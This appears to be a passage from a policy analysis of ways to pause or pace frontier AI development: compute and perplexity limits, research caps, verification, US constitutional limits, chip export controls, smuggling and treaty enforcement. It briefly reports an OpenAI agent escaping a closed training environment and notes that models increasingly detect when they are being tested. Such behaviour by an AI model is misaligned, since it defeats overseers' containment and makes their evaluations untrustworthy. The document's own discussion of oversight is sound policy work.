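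Calls for a slowdown multiplied in 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

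Two developers have already paused or delayed training. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a closed training environment. It did so "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. These delays are better evidence than a letter that the companies would accept restraint, because the companies gave something up. But each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

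### What a pause could limit

The state has to define a pause by something it can measure, because a law that said only "pause" would leave every company to decide which work had to stop.

| Limit | How a state could check it | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count chips and running time | Find methods that need less compute |
| Perplexity, a measure of text prediction | Test each model on the same hidden text | Improve the model in later training |
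| Share of computing spent on research | Audit the company's records | Relabel research as product work |
| Waiting period before a new model helps with research | Check logs of internal use | Call the model a minor update |

Training compute is the easiest of these to check from outside. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. They would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and the electricity company would know where they were. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months.

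A fixed compute limit weakens as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could stay under a limit of 10^26 operations and still train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. A regulator could lower the limit every few months, but it would have to guess how much methods had improved, including those that companies kept secret.

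### Perplexity and Anthropic's reply

A limit on what a model can do would avoid that problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to measure this. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

Perplexity applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

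perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one sixth, perplexity falls to 6, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The commitment would be voluntary, and Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

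A perplexity limit would not go out of date the way a compute limit does, because better training methods lower perplexity just as more compute does. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing AI development.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own pretraining loss over time and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write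 code by trying and being rewarded for success.

Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4o's level would therefore have let OpenAI build o3.

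In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. It could train a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite and score it as the weakest model in the world. An auditor would spot this trick, but a company could have legitimate reasons for other changes that affect perplexity, such as dividing text into pieces differently or training the model to predict several pieces at once. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

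They still support a perplexity limit as a first standard that auditors could improve. They worry more that it may come too late, because an existing pretrained model might already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then find ways to build stronger models while complying with the limit.

### Slowing AI's work on its successors

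Other proposals target that research directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

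The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, has estimated how much these waits would delay more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. On those assumptions, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

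In the same model, the estimated effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without much changing what AI can do a year later. Lifland's numbers are medians from very wide ranges, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

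A regulator could check whether a developer observed a waiting period by examining logs of which staff and programs used the new model. Deciding which models have to wait would be harder. If the rule covers only "significantly" more capable models, a developer could make ten small updates and claim that none of them qualifies.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company would improve its models more slowly but could sell more of its existing product, so this might cost it less than leaving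 chips idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in research progress by a year.

Such a cap gives companies a reason to label capabilities research as something else. Training a model to write better code for customers, for example, may also benefit the next AI system. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will be exact. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave useful capabilities research uncounted, and they ignore activities that need little computing.

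A California bill, SB 27, combines the two approaches. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of compute that the biggest developers use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027. They would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The delay would run from the last change to the model's weights, so each update would restart it. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

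Federal regulators would also have to choose a measure of capability growth before they could use the draft SAFE AI Act's power to limit it, and they would face the same difficulties as with perplexity or research compute. If the act became law in early 2027, most of its provisions would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

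### From a register of chips to a stop order

To enforce a six-month ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, the United States would first need to know where the large clusters of chips are. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above that size and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes tens of thousands of H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators could check a new register against chipmakers' sales records and electricity connections, which would make it hard for a company to leave out a whole data centre.

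Cloud providers rent computing power to many companies, so they would have to report which customers use large amounts. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model. A developer could split its work among several providers, and a regulator would notice only by adding up their reports. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also train their own models, so they would be reporting on themselves.

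The regulator could then compare each cluster's computing capacity with the use its owner reports. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If an auditor could account for 90 percent of that, the remaining tenth would be too small for a forbidden training run but enough for about 30,000 experiments of 10^21 operations each. Compute accounting is therefore a good way to detect large training runs, but not small-scale research.

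Inspectors would investigate any gap by reading job logs, training code and records of saved models. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee, which would make it harder for a company to halt a run just for an inspection. If inspectors found a forbidden run, the state could issue a stop order. The order would have to bar the company from continuing the run at another site and require it to hand over or seal the saved copies of the model. It could still let the company use the chips to serve customers. Otherwise, 100,000 idle chips would cost almost $5 million a day, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

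Sanctions work less well against secret training than against a forbidden release. A court could order a company to delete the model, but its researchers would remember what they had learned, so even an early stop order could not take away the whole gain in Becker's formula. The penalties for defying an emergency order in the FRONTIER Act's July text include prison and daily fines. Prison is probably the stronger threat here, because a secret run needs engineers to cooperate, and they have much less to gain from it than the company does.

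### What a regulator could detect

A pause on big training runs would leave companies free to search for better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check compliance with a ban on that research as well. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, but the paper openly discusses what such a halt might miss.

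The smallest experiments are effectively undetectable. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in two strong models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s fit in a single server and would take about four days to perform that many operations. Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

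Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, so researchers have to test the promising ones at a larger scale, where the tests are easier to detect. A regulator could also require developers to submit the code for every large training run, which it would then check for new methods. A secret team might still invent a new method, but it could not use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it.

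Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding a covert project. Plausibly only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and their hiring and chip rentals leave traces. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a developer's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company ran the check on all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI.

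Tests of finished models are less useful as proof. An unexplained jump in ability could justify an investigation, but researchers can't predict well what a given amount of training will produce, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Multiple employees could also sign statements that no banned research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary.

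A ban would probably reduce even undetectable research, because most companies and investors avoid illegal work. Scher informally guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 20,000 researchers now work at the frontier, that would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends on people believing that the state would enforce the ban.

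Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and AI could make it worse. A covert project now needs both chips and rare experts. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model, and there may be no human researchers who could become whistleblowers. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research. Reading every researcher's code and messages would give a state far more power over them than counting chips would.

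### The case against a pause

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan applies to some kinds of pause more than others. A rule that made developers wait for permission to train would hurt newcomers most, as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement might. A fixed limit on perplexity would do nearly the opposite, because the leaders would have to stop while others caught up. SB 27 would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Even so, companies that help write the rules can favour measures on which they already do well.

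A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. A pause that reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. Someone who thinks the risk is substantial and that a pause would reduce it will therefore accept even a large loss of benefits. Most of the disagreement is about whether a pause would reduce the risk.

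Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly if China refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is at least long enough for reasonable precautions. The concern about China is therefore a much stronger objection to a pause of several years than to a wait of 60 to 90 days.

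Progress can also build up during a pause. If researchers keep finding better methods they are not allowed to use, capabilities could jump when the limit ends, or a company that broke the rules could catch up very quickly. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues accept this but argue that the time gained is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. A state could reduce the problem by lifting the limit gradually or by restricting research too, but research is the hardest activity for it to monitor.

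### Limits under the US Constitution

American courts could strike down a pause even if the state could enforce it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licensing, under which a developer needs approval to train or release a model, and classification, under which the government keeps dangerous research secret.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop speech before it happens, which lawyers call prior restraint. Computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program abroad. A federal district court ruled that the program's source code was protected, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms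 but not its weights, which people can't read as a message.

They expect courts to accept licensing if it comes with enough procedural protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, justify a refusal and allow prompt review by a judge. A regulator that left applications unanswered for a year would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. An order to stop a training run is probably easier to defend in court than licensing, since it mainly concerns what a company does with its machines.

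The government would have to meet a much harder test to classify information. Mark and Scher write that it would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. A new training method would be harder to classify than a bomb design, because the government would have to convince a judge that publishing it could soon cause a disaster.

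Congress would also have to authorise a pause clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency can't claim a power of great economic and political importance from vague wording in an old law. Biden's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A president who used the same act to halt the whole industry would almost certainly face this objection. Mark and Scher add that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They also argue that a law should state when a developer becomes entitled to train a model, because that determines what hearing the developer is owed before the state withdraws permission.

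A limit on large training runs is fairly easy to check and to defend in court. Both are difficult with a ban on sharing or pursuing ideas, but Scher argues that a lasting halt needs such a ban as well as the limit.

### Three earlier halts

States have stopped risky research and products before, with very different tools.

| What stopped | Legal tool | How long | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Conditions on federal funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | No known open defiance, but disputes over what the pause covered |
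| Boeing 737 MAX flights in the US | Emergency order from the aviation regulator | March 2019 to November 2020 | Practically complete |
| Gene-edited babies in China | Prison under a general law on medical practice | Three-year sentence; the ban has no end date | He Jiankui broke the existing rules in secret |

The American government paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals. It could act without a new law because it was paying for the work. The National Institutes of Health halted about twenty projects at first and later exempted about half of them. The government only asked privately funded laboratories to join the pause.

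The definition was hard to apply. In 2016 the institutes asked EcoHealth Alliance, which funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its coronavirus experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth said they did not, and the institutes agreed on the condition that EcoHealth stop the experiments and report to them if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 the institutes told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report one result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A cap on "capabilities research" would lead to similar arguments about what it covers, with far more money at stake.

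The grounding of the 737 MAX is the best example of a fast and effective halt. The Federal Aviation Administration issued its order on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Airlines could not hide flights from air traffic control, and flying without permission would have endangered their whole business. But the agency had let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though it estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing also kept building the aircraft until January 2020 and parked about 400 that it could not deliver. A ban on releasing AI models would similarly let developers keep building stronger ones internally.

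China's case against He Jiankui is closer to the problem of secret AI research. He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos, and twin girls were born in 2018. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty. According to the court, his team forged ethics documents. The authorities acted only after a journalist found records of the clinical trial and He Jiankui himself announced the births. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

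A small team with ordinary laboratory equipment went unnoticed until its leader sought credit for the work. A company that found a better way to train AI would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the method could be worth billions of dollars, so the same prison term would probably deter fewer people.

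## Enforcing limits on developers in other countries

A company could keep training openly during a development pause by moving to a country without one or renting computers there. Its customers could also switch to a foreign model whose developer was never bound by the pause. A state can't send inspectors to a developer in another country, but it may control something the developer needs, such as advanced chips.

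### Relocation and foreign models

A frontier developer can't relocate as easily as most software companies because it needs so much hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion before buildings and power. Operators can still move computers abroad, however. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the American share of the world's mining doubled to about 35 percent within four months, partly because the total no longer included China's share.

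In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) warns of "compute havens", countries whose weak rules would attract developers as tax havens attract profits. Belfield expects other states to stop selling chips to such a haven because it would undercut their safety rules and their industries.

Renting computers abroad is easier for a developer than moving there, because its staff can stay where they are. A state can deal with this by applying its law to every developer based in its territory, wherever the computers are.

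The United States has much less power over foreign models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If the United States kept a dangerous model off the market for a year, people might be able to download an equally capable one well before the year ended.

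In 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that an American pause might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

### What a state can withhold

| What the developer needs | How a state can use it | Main cost to that state |
|---|---|---|
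| Customers | Fine the developer or block its service | Local businesses lose a useful product |
| Chips | Refuse export licences | Chipmakers lose sales, and buyers develop their own chips |
| Cloud services | Forbid data centres to serve the developer | Cloud companies lose customers to foreign rivals |
| Finance | Forbid investment or cut off access to banks | Investors lose profits, and other countries look for alternatives to its banks |
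| Staff | Forbid citizens to work for the developer | Some experts may emigrate |

Governments usually apply their laws to foreign companies by making compliance a condition of access to customers, as the EU does in its AI Act. This works on a company that wants those customers. When Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, however, Italians could still download the company's models and run them on their own computers.

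Withholding components can have a much stronger effect. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and banned it from buying American parts for seven years. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team chosen by the American government. A foreign developer that depended on American chips might accept safety inspectors on similar terms. But President Trump had stepped in to rescue ZTE during trade talks with China, which shows how easily a government can trade away such a penalty.

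The United States has also restricted China's access to American investment and workers. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In October 2022, Commerce barred Americans without a licence from helping China make advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. These measures have less effect on countries that have their own investors and engineers, as China does.

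The target can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year. The wider trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

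### How far chip controls limit China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best chip it now licenses for China is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China wants to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. He may be underestimating Chinese chips for some uses. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, although serving a model to customers is less demanding than training a frontier model.

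The controls have also cost American companies money. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and orders as a result.

Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate covers only two sites, so China's total share could be higher or lower.

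A 93 percent gap in data centre size has left models only a few months apart. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, renting others abroad, buying smuggled ones or learning from American models. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, neither of which shows up in its best model's test scores. Chip controls therefore look better suited to slowing a developer than to stopping one.

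Until recently, a Chinese company could get around the controls legally by renting American chips in a third country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years for 10^26. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading one job across them.

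The new rule avoids the legal problem in Commerce's June order to Anthropic, because it regulates the sale of the chips instead of treating remote use as an export. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. But the rule also formally abolished a January 2025 worldwide control on model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

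### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smuggled chips are outside any licensing system. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is less than a quarter of the number that any of the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. But if those 140,000 chips were all H100s and in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations within a month, so even that many would matter a great deal under a development pause.

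The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that suspicion does not always lead to sanctions. Commerce Department investigators began examining in 2024 whether Megaspeed was routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, although the government had neither blacklisted the company nor sent Nvidia an is-informed letter about it.

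*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". In June 2026, an is-informed letter took Anthropic's models offline within hours. If Nvidia's account is correct, Commerce could have used such a letter to stop sales to Megaspeed but did not.

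According to Nvidia, Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November. Members of two House committees questioned him behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December. He began by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang then admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made on the company.

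Those gaps matter legally because the law treats a seller that deliberately avoids finding out where its chips are going as if it knew. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman accused Huang of this. Huang said in his prepared statement that Nvidia had complied with all export-control laws.

Two days later the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public, including about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. She is not related to him, and US officials suspect her of spying for China. Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked why the government had let the sales happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). On 8 December Holt (2026), in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly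 redirecting NVIDIA chips*, reported the first known criminal charges, against an executive who had worked with Megaspeed. If investigators' suspicions were right, the chips had by then been available for use in China for about two years.

Technical measures could make the diversion of chips easier to detect. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity and recording each sale in a register. The register could start with reports from only six companies. Chips could also respond to a coded signal, and the delay in the response would show if a chip was far from where it should be. A stricter version would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a digital certificate. That would let a state switch off smuggled chips, but few foreign buyers would want hardware that another government could disable.

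### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop a developer from training its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

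Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official says the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American developers. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

The case for an American pause depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models. If they rely on it heavily, their progress would slow once American models stopped improving, and they would take longer to overtake than the three-month gap suggests. If they rely on their own research, the United States would lose its lead during a pause almost as fast as the gap suggests.

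An American developer can ban the accounts it catches or check its customers' identities, though identity checks make the product less convenient for everyone. The government could also put the foreign companies on its export blacklist, but a company that already has trouble buying American chips legally has less to lose from blacklisting than ZTE did.

### Two designs for a treaty

A treaty to limit AI development would have to forbid something that inspectors can measure, let them check for it in every country with enough chips, and set a penalty for a state that cheats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set and monitor safety standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Belfield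 also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would forbid members to export advanced chips to states that don't meet those standards.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop the development of superintelligence | Allow frontier training under common safety rules |
| Training | Forbidden above 10^24 operations; needs approval from 10^22 | National regulators may require approval for the largest runs |
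| Inspection | All clusters larger than 16 H100s, plus suspected secret sites | Remote monitoring first, later visits to the largest data centres |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | An international agency, probably without China |
| Penalty for a state | Trade sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Loss of access to advanced chips |

The first design is far stricter than any current law. Its ban would begin at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 model, trained with about 4 × 10^24, would already exceed it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so Scher and colleagues think they can leave smaller clusters alone. They also want to restrict research, because better methods would undermine the limit. They assume that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a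 third each year, so after five years 16 chips could do what would take almost 4,000 today.

Belfield's design requires less of states and gives them a reason to join, since members would get chips and share the benefits of AI. It could also start without China, because nearly all the companies important to making advanced chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But it would then exclude the developers most likely to overtake American ones during a pause. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency in chips years if not decades away. Grunewald and Fist's estimate and Huawei's progress make both points less certain. Belfield also concedes that importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a system in which a few states decide who may have the technology.

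### Who would punish the United States or China?

An AI treaty needs someone to act on the violations inspectors find, but most work on such treaties focuses on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, leaves enforcement out of its scope.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours. But the executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had cheated. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested such an inspection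 under the convention.

If the council is deadlocked, a member with credible evidence may take "protective actions" alone, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The council reviews these actions only afterwards, and members promise not to treat measured ones as aggression. Either nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if the other bombed its data centres. The penalty in Belfield's design would be useless against the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, and China would probably not be a member.

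International efforts to control nuclear weapons have been better at detecting violations than at punishing them. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed trade sanctions, which it later extended to most of the country's exports, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored these sanctions. To prevent a similar exit from an AI agreement, Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender all its large chip clusters, but a state determined to leave would have little reason to hand them over.

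The UN Security Council first imposed trade sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Sanctions that slow would be useless for AI, where a developer can catch up in months. Trade sanctions did help to produce the 2015 agreement, under which Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and admitted more inspectors.

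The United States left that agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, and nobody could penalise the United States for leaving. European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers, and Iran later enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, after which the IAEA could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. In November 2026, Trump was still raising Iran's nuclear programme with Xi Jinping.

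The Iran agreement included a useful way around vetoes. If a member complained of a serious breach, the old UN trade sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons for now, so it has never had to disarm a great power by force. An AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading countries first. The closer precedents are agreements between the superpowers, in which the main penalty for a violation was that the other side would stop complying too. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a missile defence treaty. The United States refused to conclude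 a major new arms agreement while the radar stood, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled it. American pressure worked less well under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014, failed to change its behaviour and withdrew in 2019.

For AI, the equivalent penalty is that the other country resumes full-speed training. This could deter a government that fears an uncontrolled race more than it wants to win one, as in the assurance game between companies, but not a government that expects to gain a decisive lead before anybody notices.

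### The talks so far

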